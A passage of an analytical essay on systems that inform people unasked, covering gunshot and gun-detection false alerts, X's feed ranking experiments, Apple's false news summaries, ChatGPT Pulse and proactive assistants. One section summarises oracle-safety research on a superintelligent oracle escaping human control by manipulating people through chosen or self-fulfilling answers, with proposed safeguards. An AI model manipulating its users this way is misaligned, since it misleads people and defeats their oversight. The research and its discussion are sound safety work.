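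A minute can matter a great deal to someone who is bleeding. SoundThinking says, based on its own analysis, that its Chicago alerts led police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 calls did during the period the inspector general studied. The analysis doesn't establish how many of them survived because help came sooner, but it is the strongest argument for accepting many false alerts. Low precision may be worthwhile if even one alert in 60 leads to a wounded person whom nobody has reported.

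Studies of overall crime are less encouraging. The Chicago Office of Inspector General cites a study of 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 that found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. However, county totals could hide an effect in the few neighbourhoods with sensors. In St. Louis, police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80% after ShotSpotter was introduced and 911 calls about shots fell by about 30%, but the sensors did not significantly reduce crime.

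Gunshot-related calls also fell in Detroit, by 42.1%, before starting to rise again the following year. The University of Michigan brief interprets the drop as a sign that residents were reporting less. If people stop calling because they expect the microphones to alert the police, some alerts merely replace their calls, and the police lose one way to confirm that an alert was right.

New York's police spent 427 hours on false and doubtful alerts in June 2023, counting one officer for each response. That is about three and a half hours for each confirmed shooting. The department does not normally calculate this time, so the auditors matched two sets of records to estimate it.

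### People who never chose the system

Alerts can do more harm by leading police to stop people than by wasting officers' time. Chicago police recorded stopping a total of 1,740 people after 1,056 of the 50,176 alerts. They recovered a gun in 152 of those 1,056 cases, or 14%. Some of the other stops may have been justified, but many of the people stopped had probably just been near a loud noise.

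The break-even threshold is lower when the police ignore harm to bystanders. Suppose the benefit of reaching a real shooting is 100 and each response uses officer time worth 1. If the department ignores harm to bystanders, C is zero and the threshold is 1%. Now suppose that one false alert in 50 leads to a wrongful stop, and that each such stop does harm worth 1,000. The average harm per false alert, C, is then 20, and the threshold rises to 21/120, or 17.5%. These values are invented, but they show how a department could reasonably accept an alert that neighbourhood residents would reject.

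Alerts can also affect people long after officers have left. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match a particular alert. In a sample of these reports, many referred to how often alerts occurred in the area. The office concluded that the system had changed how some officers saw and treated people there. If many of those alerts were false, they helped make officers suspicious of people who had nothing to do with them.

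The harm of a false alert depends heavily on how the police respond. Officers who first check a street camera, as officers in New York sometimes can, are less likely to confront an innocent person than officers who expect an armed offender. A police department could therefore make a doubtful alert acceptable by changing how its officers respond to it.

### An armed response to a cancelled alert

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting outside with friends after football practice. He told The Banner that he had just eaten a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. Police officers arrived, pointed guns at him and handcuffed him. They searched him and found only the bag.

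Omnilert's software had flagged an image of Allen as a possible gun. Its employees review such images before passing them to a school, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*. The company told CBS News Baltimore that this one closely resembled a gun and that it had been "verified and forwarded within seconds", as The Independent reports. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

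| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert reached the school district |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

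The district's reviewers cancelled the mistaken alert within two minutes, but the principal didn't notice at first. The alert had gone to 15 people at once, five from the school system and ten from the county police. People outside the safety office received it only for information and were supposed to contact that office with any concerns. According to The Banner's summary of findings by Maryland's inspector general for education, the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, which could explain why the principal missed the cancellation. The principal then tried to reach safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

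Software had flagged a possible gun, and three trained people had decided there wasn't one, but the patrol officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. The warning they received conveyed none of the uncertainty. Someone who gets a warning second-hand may not know how doubtful it originally was.

Omnilert said its system "operated as designed" because it detected a possible threat and sent it for human review. That is true of the software, but the whole chain of people and messages harmed the pupil. Testing the software's accuracy would not have revealed the danger of sending alerts to people who weren't responsible for checking them.

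### When to put the human check

The district expected false alarms. It had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Even if each of its 9,500 cameras raised only one false alarm every five years, staff would receive about five a day.

Human review can make such a detector usable if reviewers finish before anyone else receives the alert. At Kenwood, a two-minute delay would have kept the alert from the principal. In a real shooting, people could die because of that delay, which is the best reason for warning the school immediately. A compromise would be to send early warnings only to people who can take harmless precautions, and to let only the reviewers call the police. A cancellation should also replace the original alert on every screen, so that nobody reads the alert without learning that it was cancelled.

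The inspector general similarly recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see the alert in the same form, and that the district reconsider how many people received it. The inspector general also called for training twice a year. The district said that principals had received training before the system went live, but investigators couldn't verify this because nobody provided attendance records.

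Human review also does not ensure that an alert is correct. Omnilert's employees and the district's reviewers reached opposite conclusions about the same incident within minutes. ShotSpotter's reviewers have less than a minute to judge an alert by sound alone, and SoundThinking acknowledges that fireworks can sound like gunfire.

Allen is Black, and his family suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias and noted that the software looks at objects and doesn't consider race or gender. But software can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input, so comparing false alarm rates between groups would be a better test. That comparison still wouldn't show whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils, which is the family's other concern.

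In November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the school district, the county, and several officials and police officers. They allege that officials introduced the system with "no standards or protocols" against false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The district did have a procedure for cancelling alerts, so the dispute may depend on whether that procedure was adequate and whether staff knew how to follow it.

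The Maryland case also raises the question of whether a company that sells a detector is liable for its false alarms (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). If it is, the company must pay for part of the harm to bystanders, which gives it a reason to raise the detector's alert threshold. New York's contract gave SoundThinking the opposite incentive, because it penalised the company for missed shootings but not for false alerts.

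## Ranked social media feeds and the limits of accuracy

Unlike a false gun alert, a social media feed can mislead people even if everything in it is true. Gooen counts recommender systems as informers. Ranked feeds are a good test of an objection to every threshold discussed so far. The objection is that no accuracy figure can justify letting a system inform people unasked, because accuracy describes single messages, while people form beliefs from the whole selection.

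Suppose 100 people take a new medicine, 80 get better, and all 100 post truthfully about it. A feed displays ten of these posts, nine from people who did not get better. A fact-checker would count the feed's precision as 100%, but a reader will conclude that the medicine usually fails.

The break-even formula doesn't account for this problem because it weighs each message separately, while a message's benefit and harm depend on what else the reader has read. The ninth story of failure is as true as the first, but it tells her almost nothing new and strengthens a wrong impression.

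### How X ranks posts

In March 2023 Twitter, which became X that July, published the code behind its main feed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes how the ranking works. A model uses several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past activity to predict how likely the user is to reply to each candidate post, repost it, like it, watch its video, or react negatively. X then multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and ranks the posts by the sum. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5.

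X cut the weight of a reply to 5 in the figures it published in August 2026. Two invented posts show how much this can matter, if the other two weights stay the same:

| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | Score in 2023 | Score with the new reply weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to a politician | 2% | 1% | 4% | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Photograph of a comet | 0.5% | 3% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The insult ranks first under the old weight and the comet under the new one, although the predictions are the same and could be perfectly calibrated. Better predictions would not settle which order is better for the reader, because the order also depends on what X has decided to count. None of these three weights raises a post's rank for being true or useful.

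### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a list of recent tweets. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter had selected for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets in random order. The second set was a useful comparison because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

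The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets usually vary. A positive number means Twitter's selection scored higher than the recent tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
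| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users liked Twitter's selection slightly better overall than the tweets they would have seen without ranking, but they liked its political tweets less. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So time spent on a feed is a poor guide to whether people want what is in it, much as accepting an assistant's suggestion does not show that it helped.

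The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They reported how they felt straight after reading each tweet, and those feelings may not last. Milli and colleagues also did not measure whether the tweets were true, and some of the angry ones may have been false. The audit therefore shows that ranking changes the tone of a feed, but not that true posts alone would mislead anyone.

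### Field experiments on X

Three research teams have since tested whether a different selection changes people's attitudes. None of them needed X's cooperation.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two parallel experiments with 1,256 users in total during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy. In one experiment, a browser extension moved posts with at least four of these signs further down the feed. After a week, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a control group, on a 0-to-100 scale (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). In the other experiment, the extension added such posts, and participants felt 2.5 degrees colder.

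The first of these experiments is the cleanest evidence that order alone can matter. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, and anyone who scrolled far enough would still have found the hostile posts. But the lower end of the confidence interval is close to zero, and the final survey came only a day after the experiment ended. Participants were less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but not in the final survey. The time they spent on X and how often they reposted or liked posts did not change significantly.

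X's own ranking had a different effect, moving the views of people who switched to it in a conservative direction. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 4,965 American users were paid to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either the ranked feed or the chronological one, assigned at random. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed before, switching to the ranked feed shifted views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

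Switching the ranking off did not measurably change the other participants' views. Switching it on or off did not affect which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching it off had no effect because the ranked feed had already led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. This is plausible, since people who switched to the ranked feed followed more such accounts. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in how easily a feed could influence them.

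*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longest of the three experiments, tested five alternative rankings on X, Facebook and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants. It found some of the smallest effects. Together, the five rankings reduced dislike of the other party by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the same kind of scale. People spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X but less time on Facebook and Reddit, and they reported slightly worse experiences. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side. The extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones, so a platform that adopted these rankings might see larger effects. But the team tested ten main outcomes, and the result for polarisation only just reached significance.

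These experiments support the claim that changing the selection of posts moves some attitudes a little. They don't show that the ranked feeds misled anyone. A conservative shift is not an error in itself, any more than a liberal one would be. A chronological feed also isn't a neutral standard, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

### Steering people with true statements

Twitter's ranking selected angrier tweets, and it could have done so without anyone at the company wanting angrier politics. A system with its own aims could choose what people read to influence them, a danger researchers first analysed in oracles. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) imagine an extremely intelligent oracle that is trying to escape human control. Even if it can only answer questions, it can affect the world because people act on its answers. They note that very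 weak manipulative oracles already exist, such as news aggregators that reinforce what their users think.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to a longer paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, considers an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". This restriction would slow any attempt at manipulation, but the oracle could still steer events through its choice of answers.

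A system that also chooses the topic has far more room to do this. A feed that fills ten places from 1,000 candidate posts has about 10³⁰ possible results. That is about 100 bits, or as much choice as 100 yes-or-no answers, even if people wrote every post and all of them are true. A sepsis alert leaves hardly any room for choice, because its subject never changes and it can only sound or stay silent. Accuracy is therefore much closer to a sufficient test for the sepsis alert than for the feed.

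Some proposed safeguards also depend on a person asking the questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests checking a random sample of an oracle's past answers, perhaps a thousand, which would give a good estimate of how truthful the oracle is. The same check on the feed about the medicine would find that all ten posts are true, but it would not test how the feed selected them.

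Armstrong and O'Rourke propose limiting an oracle to a list of answers known to be safe. They warn that answers that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination, so the oracle must be rewarded for each answer alone and never for the results of a long series. Platforms that choose a ranking because it keeps users coming back are rewarding the results of a long series.

The authors also discuss predictions that come true because people hear them. In their simulation, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicts. Suppose the company would have made 6 if the oracle had said nothing. If the oracle predicts 6, the profit is 7.8 and the prediction is wrong. If it predicts 10.5, the profit is exactly 10.5:

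0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5

An accuracy test would therefore favour the prediction that distorts the outcome more. People who use an oracle can protect themselves by not asking such questions, but they lose that protection when the system picks the subject. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other solution would still work for some messages. They would permanently hide a few of the oracle's predictions from everyone, have an automated system check these against the outcome, and reward the oracle only for those predictions. This resembles training a system on the results of a silent trial.

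This work deliberately makes extreme assumptions, and the experiments on X did not test for a system with plans of its own. The experiments do lend some support to one premise of the argument, that a selection can influence people who haven't noticed it.

### Measuring a selection

The objection goes too far if it means that no measurement could justify letting an AI system inform people unasked. Researchers can measure a system's selection of messages, as well as the messages themselves, in at least four ways.

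| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | Share of the available posts a reader would have wanted that the feed left out | She has to judge posts she never saw |
| Balance | How common a view or kind of source is in the feed, compared with all available posts | Someone must decide what a fair mixture is |
| Satisfaction on reflection | Share of displayed posts that she says she wants | She may prefer posts that flatter her own side |
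| Effect on the reader | Difference in knowledge or attitudes from a control group | Slow, and the effects are small |

Suppose a reader wants to see eight of 20 available posts, and her feed shows her ten of the 20, including five she wants. Her satisfaction is 50%, and the feed has omitted three of the eight, or 38%. The first figure is precision and the second is one minus recall, with "wanted" in place of "true". A platform could measure both by occasionally asking users about a random sample of the posts it had rejected as well as the posts it showed. The audit of Twitter could not do this properly, because the 20 or so tweets it collected per person were a tiny part of what Twitter could have shown.

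Measuring a feed's balance is easier than judging whether an imbalance is a fault. In the medicine example, failures make up 20% of the available posts but 90% of the feed. That is misleading for a patient who wants to know her chances, but it may be just what a doctor investigating failures needs. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists were 27% more common. These figures alone are not enough to show that the ranking is at fault, though many people would consider it so.

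Ranking a feed by what readers say they want can make it more one-sided. Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets for each reader by whether she had said she wanted to see more like them. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards her opponents was about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between tweets a reader had rated equally by favouring the less hostile ones, hostile content fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided. This suggests that giving a little weight to a second measure can correct some of the faults of the first.

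The measures can also conflict. One of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested added posts from 95 credible news outlets with a range of political views, up to 15% of the feed. It reduced dislike of the other party by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened people's experience by 0.068. Of all the experiments, this one came closest to testing accurate information alone, and it had no significant effect on what people knew about the news.

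A developer could set a separate minimum for each measure, as some hospitals do for recall and false alarms. Choosing the minimums would involve the same sort of judgement as choosing B and C in the break-even formula, and people with different politics would probably disagree, especially about balance. These difficulties are a reason to publish the minimums and debate them, but they don't justify using accuracy in place of the other measures.

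### User control and human editors

Letting people choose the criteria would avoid some of these disagreements. On the social network Bluesky, users can subscribe to feeds that other people build with their own rules. *Predicting Custom-Feed Returns for New Bluesky Posts* (2026) tracks 5,000 public feeds of this kind. Someone who subscribes to a feed of astronomy photographs has in effect asked a standing question, so the feed is closer to an oracle than X's ranking is.

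Control of this kind helps only those who use it. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed, which was X's default. The ranking may also affect people's later choices, since it influenced which accounts they followed.

Publishing the code may help people understand what they are choosing. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), Elon Musk said in March 2023 that publication would let anyone interested work out "with reasonable accuracy" what X would probably display. He later said that a lightweight version of Grok, a large language model, would replace the ranking algorithm. A published weight of 5 for replies is easy to understand, but it is much harder to work out why a large model predicts that a particular post will get replies.

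Supporters of ranked feeds can also argue that it would be unfair to require perfect balance from software, since newspaper editors have always chosen what their readers see and nobody requires them to prove that their front pages are balanced. But newspapers are easier to scrutinize, because everyone who buys the paper gets the same front page and rival papers can report what it left out. A personal feed is different for each user, and usually nobody else sees it. When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing, although this includes the control groups, whose feeds had not been re-ranked. Platforms could allow some of the scrutiny that newspapers receive by giving outside researchers random samples of both the posts they displayed and the posts they passed over.

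## Apple's news summaries and ChatGPT Pulse

The feeds described above choose among posts that people wrote. A language model can also write the message itself, so its developer has to worry about false statements as well as a misleading selection. Apple and OpenAI have both released consumer products that do this. Apple's phones summarised news organisations' alerts, but Apple suspended these summaries after they produced false headlines. OpenAI's ChatGPT Pulse researched a few subjects overnight and presented the results in the morning. OpenAI retired Pulse, but the reasons it gave concerned what users found useful, not errors.

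### A false headline under the BBC's name

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, can summarize a stack of iPhone notifications from the same app. In December 2024, a summary of BBC News alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", followed by stories about Syria and South Korea, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*. Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. He was in a Pennsylvania prison, as MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024) reports, and the summary made the false story appear to come from the BBC.

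According to Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*, the BBC contacted Apple "to raise this concern and fix the problem" and said that Apple had declined to comment. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged Apple to disable the feature.

Apple's software had already made a similar mistake. On 21 November, it summarized a New York Times alert as news that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested (Tom's Guide's *Apple faces criticism after shockingly bad Apple Intelligence headline errors*). The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest. Shortening a headline easily causes this kind of error, because it may remove the word that made the headline true. The mistake was public before the feature reached British users in December.

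Apple's summariser controlled less than most systems that inform people unasked. The BBC's editors chose the stories and when to send them, and the software chose only the wording. Its summaries still gave people false information they had not asked for, under the name of a news organisation they trusted.

### How accurate a summary has to be

Silence has a value of zero in the break-even formula. For a summary, silence means leaving the original headlines on the screen, where anyone can read them in a few seconds. The benefit of a correct summary, B, is therefore just the few seconds it saves. It takes no more attention than the headlines it replaces, so A is zero and the threshold is:

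p* = C / (B + C)

If a false headline does 50 times as much harm as a correct summary does good, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%. Because a correct summary does so little good, the system must be very accurate even if its errors are only moderately harmful.

Combining headlines makes this threshold harder to reach. If the software shortens each headline correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, a summary of three headlines is entirely correct only 97% of the time (0.99³). To reach 98%, it must get each headline right about 99.3% of the time. A longer summary saves the reader more time, which lowers the threshold somewhat, but it also gives the software more chances to report a death or an arrest that never happened.

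Counting only the harm to the reader leaves out the BBC, which may lose her trust over words it didn't write. The BBC is similar to the bystanders in the earlier cases of gunshot and weapon alerts, because it can be harmed by a system that Apple and the phone's owner chose.

The programmer Simon Willison thinks it is irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines without human review. In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, he writes that, as he understands it, a small model with 3 billion parameters generates the summaries on the phone. If so, no editor could check a summary before it appears, because each phone generates its own from whatever notifications are waiting. His argument therefore supports leaving news out of the feature, or asking publishers to write a shorter version of each headline themselves.

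Summaries of news headlines are also unusually easy to test. Headlines are public and plentiful, and anyone who has the original can see whether a summary changes its meaning. A developer can run the software on thousands of old headlines without showing readers the results. Summaries of private messages are much harder to test because the messages are confidential and a stranger may not understand the jokes in them.

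Apple first proposed to show users more clearly when AI had changed the words, according to *Apple says it will ‘clarify’ AI summaries after botching BBC headlines*. A clearer label would have been fairer to the BBC but of little use to readers, because opening the stack of notifications to check a summary takes up the few seconds it was supposed to save.

Apple suspended the summaries for news apps later in January 2025. Readers lost very little, because they could still see the original headlines. People would lose more if a company suspended a system that finds information they would otherwise miss.

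### What Pulse sent each morning

OpenAI released Pulse on 25 September 2025 to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Knows What You Need Before You Ask*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) argues that a chatbot that only answers questions is limited by what people know to ask for. The mathematics tutor in the first section illustrated the same argument for informers.

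Each night, ChatGPT looked through a subscriber's past conversations, its saved memories about them and their feedback on earlier updates. It then researched subjects they might find useful and presented its findings the next day as illustrated cards. Subscribers could also let it read their Gmail and Google Calendar, but both connections were off by default. An OpenAI product manager who demonstrated Pulse had received news about Arsenal football club, ideas for family Halloween costumes, and an itinerary for a trip with a toddler.

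OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* lists the signals that determined the subjects, including the subscriber's memories and connected apps, ratings of earlier cards, direct requests, and news related to subjects they had explored before. Subscribers could tap "Curate" to ask for something specific for the next day. OpenAI checked the subjects for harmful content that violated its policies, but this check did not test whether the cards were true.

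Pulse took little attention to use. It delivered one limited set of cards a day, which subscribers could scan at a glance, and most cards disappeared after a day unless the subscriber saved them or asked a follow-up question. A useless card therefore wasted almost no time, so Pulse could reasonably show suggestions that would have been too doubtful to justify interrupting someone at work.

The evidence OpenAI gave at launch came from college students who had tested Pulse. OpenAI said many had begun to find it useful once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see, and published some of the cards they liked best. OpenAI warns that Pulse "won't always get things right", but neither the announcement nor the help page gives the share of cards that were accurate or useful.

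### Errors that feedback misses

One of those students, Isaac Seiler, had been discussing how to arrange his time off during a grant period in Taiwan. Pulse suggested that he plan around the dates when train tickets went on sale. He said this was information he "would have never come across or looked for otherwise".

An error would also be hardest to notice in this situation. If the card had given the wrong date, someone who didn't know that tickets went on sale in batches would have had no reason to doubt it. OpenAI's example of a mistake is a tip for a project the subscriber has already finished. She would recognise the mistake immediately and could tap the thumbs-down button.

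Feedback of this kind is good for teaching a system what interests people, but worse for measuring how often the system is wrong. Suppose Pulse sends a subscriber five cards a day, 4% of them contain a false statement, and she notices one false statement in four. In 20 days she receives 100 cards, four of which contain a false statement, and she catches one, so the error rate looks like 1% to her. She might not report that error, since most people didn't click anything on the automated code comments at Google, and OpenAI would then see an even lower rate.

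Her ratings could even make errors more frequent, if she likes surprising cards and surprising cards are more often false. OpenAI could detect this by having people check the facts in a random sample of cards, including unrated ones. The checkers would need subscribers' consent to read cards based on private mail. Alternatively, they could use invented accounts, as some tests of experimental assistants do.

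### Why OpenAI retired Pulse

OpenAI had planned to extend Pulse to the cheaper Plus subscription and eventually to everyone. In 2026 it instead gave subscribers 14 days' notice that it was retiring the feature. The notice refers only to Pro subscribers, so Pulse had evidently not reached anyone else.

OpenAI explains in the notice that it had learned proactive features are most useful when they are personal, lead to action and let the user steer them. People had also made heavy use of scheduled tasks, instructions that ChatGPT carries out at set times, after OpenAI added these to Pulse. It therefore directed subscribers to scheduled tasks for their daily updates. OpenAI doesn't mention errors, so it would be a mistake to count Pulse as a system that its developer withdrew for being unreliable.

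The change moved ChatGPT away from informing people unasked, because a scheduled task is a standing request, like a subscription to a feed of astronomy photographs. The user chooses the subject and the timing, which gives the system some of the evidence that a question normally provides. Before the launch, the students had already said that Pulse became useful once they told it what they wanted.

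How much difference this makes depends on the request. OpenAI suggests asking for "daily suggestions based on my past chats and emails" that the user might find interesting. A user who asks for this has agreed to receive messages but has told ChatGPT almost nothing about what they should contain. Event-triggered tasks can be much more specific. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers have been able since August to set ChatGPT to respond to a new email, such as one announcing that registration has opened. Precision and recall are easy to define for that task because registration has either opened or not.

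### A quota of suggestions

The suggested replacement for Pulse also shows how a fixed quota differs from a threshold. *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, reproduces a longer prompt by Justin Bleuel of the ChatGPT team. The prompt tells ChatGPT to choose four to six items that are "genuinely relevant today".

Suppose that on Monday ChatGPT finds six items, each with a 70% chance of being useful. On Tuesday, only one item has a 70% chance, and the rest have a 20% chance. A model that follows the prompt must include at least three of the weak items on Tuesday to reach four. A model that only sends items with at least a 50% chance of being useful would send one.

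| Rule | Monday | Expected precision | Tuesday | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four to six items | 6 items | 70% | 4 items | about 33% |
| Only items above 50% | 6 items | 70% | 1 item | 70% |

The quota can be reasonable. If a useful item has a benefit of 10, looking at any item does a harm of 1, and a useless one does no other harm, the break-even threshold is 0.10, and even Tuesday's weak items are worth showing. If looking at an item does a harm of 3, the threshold rises to 0.30 and those items are no longer worth showing. A quota therefore suits a page that people glance at over breakfast much better than messages that make a phone buzz.

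The word "relevant" in the prompt doesn't fix this. A language model asked for at least four relevant items will probably return four even if fewer are relevant, just as REMORA's search returned its closest matches even when nothing in the store fitted. A better instruction would let the model send nothing when it finds nothing relevant.

### Dots and Muse

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects the next major kind of AI product to run constantly in the background. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase* quotes him as saying that most people don't know how to use AI well, and describes his imagined customer, who wants an agent they can use without understanding what it can do. This goes further than the argument for Pulse, which is that people don't know what to ask. People who also don't know what the system can do will find it hard to tell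 when it should have told them something and didn't.

Meta launched such an assistant, Muse, for adults in September 2026 (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). OpenAI followed on 29 September, announcing "always-on agents" called dots in *Introducing dots*. A startup called Instinct had also attracted a lot of attention with its own personal assistant.

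These products support Gooen's claim that turning an oracle into an informer is technically easy. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's work on business products, said in October that much of what dots do was already possible with Codex, the company's programming tool, though it took more effort. *OpenAI подолав шлях від чат-бота до інструменту кодування та особистого помічника* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report of his talk, quotes him as saying that the product was largely a matter of how the company presented the technology to users.

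The two companies' own examples give an idea of what the assistants volunteer:

| Assistant | What it may point out or suggest unasked | What it asks permission for |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | A higher internet bill, a price cut on a recent purchase, a scheduling conflict | Purchases and other important actions |
| Muse | A shopping list based on a saved recipe, a menu for a dinner party | Sensitive actions, such as purchases and sending emails |

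Most of the examples for dots concern facts that a user can check. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's refund policy, and starts a claim once the user approves. The user could easily discover an error in the price, and a correct alert is worth much more than a costume idea. Under the formula, a fairly low precision would be acceptable for such alerts, provided that checking them takes only a minute.

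Missed events are a bigger problem for dots than they were for Pulse. Nobody relied on Pulse to mention Arsenal, but a person whose assistant watches her bills may stop reading them. Suppose she used to notice five out of ten price rises herself and now leaves the job to the assistant. She is better off if it catches seven but worse off if it catches only three, even if every alert it sends is correct. She also can't use a thumbs-down to report a missed price rise, because there is no alert to rate.

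Early reviews are weak evidence on this point. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* describes a reviewer connecting a dot to his Gmail and learning something about his forthcoming book that even his publisher didn't know. His experience shows that a dot can find valuable information unasked. But a reviewer naturally remembers such a discovery and has no comparable way to notice what the dot overlooked.

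### Stricter rules for actions than for messages

Both companies restrict what their assistants may do much more tightly than what they may tell their users. When a dot searches unprompted, which OpenAI calls "proactive research", it can read the sources its user has permitted and save private notes, but its research tools can't message other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* adds that users can't relax these limits. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts and rules set by users.

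According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can't send anything to the internet unless a separate agent, Sentinel, approves it, and Sentinel asks the user when necessary. Users decide which apps Muse can reach and what it may do in them, such as only read mail or also send messages. They can also see a record of what it has done and plans to do.

This order of priorities makes sense, since an assistant can't take back an email but its user can ignore a bad suggestion. However, asking for the user's approval gives her control over the decision, not an independent source of facts. If a dot misreads the refund policy and recommends a claim, its user will probably approve it because she trusts the dot's reading.

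The controls that the companies describe mostly cover what the assistant can access and do, not how sure it must be before it raises an alert. OpenClaw's settings don't cover that either. A user could tell the assistant to report unusual bills only when it is at least 90% sure, but that instruction would mean little unless the assistant was well calibrated.

When dots launched, users couldn't view or edit a dot's individual memories, and disconnecting an app didn't delete what the dot had already saved from it. A dot could therefore keep acting on wrong information about its user, who had no way to find the source. Resetting the dot deleted its memories, but also its conversations and scheduled tasks. OpenAI has since added a privacy centre to help users understand and manage what dots can access and how it uses their information.

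### Why access widened

OpenAI first offered dots to Pro subscribers and some business customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. On 2 December 2026 it added Plus subscribers and those countries. Altman had told Sabrina Ortiz, a technology reporter, that the first release was so limited because dots needed a lot of computing power and because a small release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used them (Ortiz 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI told her that greater efficiency had made the expansion possible.

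Neither of these is a reliability threshold. OpenAI says that dots have become more reliable, follow instructions better, and are less likely to ask for permission they already have. The December announcement gives no figures for these improvements and no false-alarm rate. It refers readers to a system card, a document about a model's risks and tests, for how OpenAI tests the protections that make a dot wait for approval. Those protections concern actions, so they could work perfectly in a dot that often raised false alarms.

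The closest independent figure comes from the HALO tests, where 72% of the best model's interventions were accepted, but dots are a different system and work with real mail.

Consent became weaker as access widened, at least in companies. In September, organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise could try a test version of dots, which was off by default. By December, dots were on by default in Enterprise workspaces. Employees still choose which apps to connect, so they keep some control over what a dot can tell them. But many people will have the assistant because nobody turned it off, as with the ranked feed on X.

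### Opt-in as a substitute for a threshold

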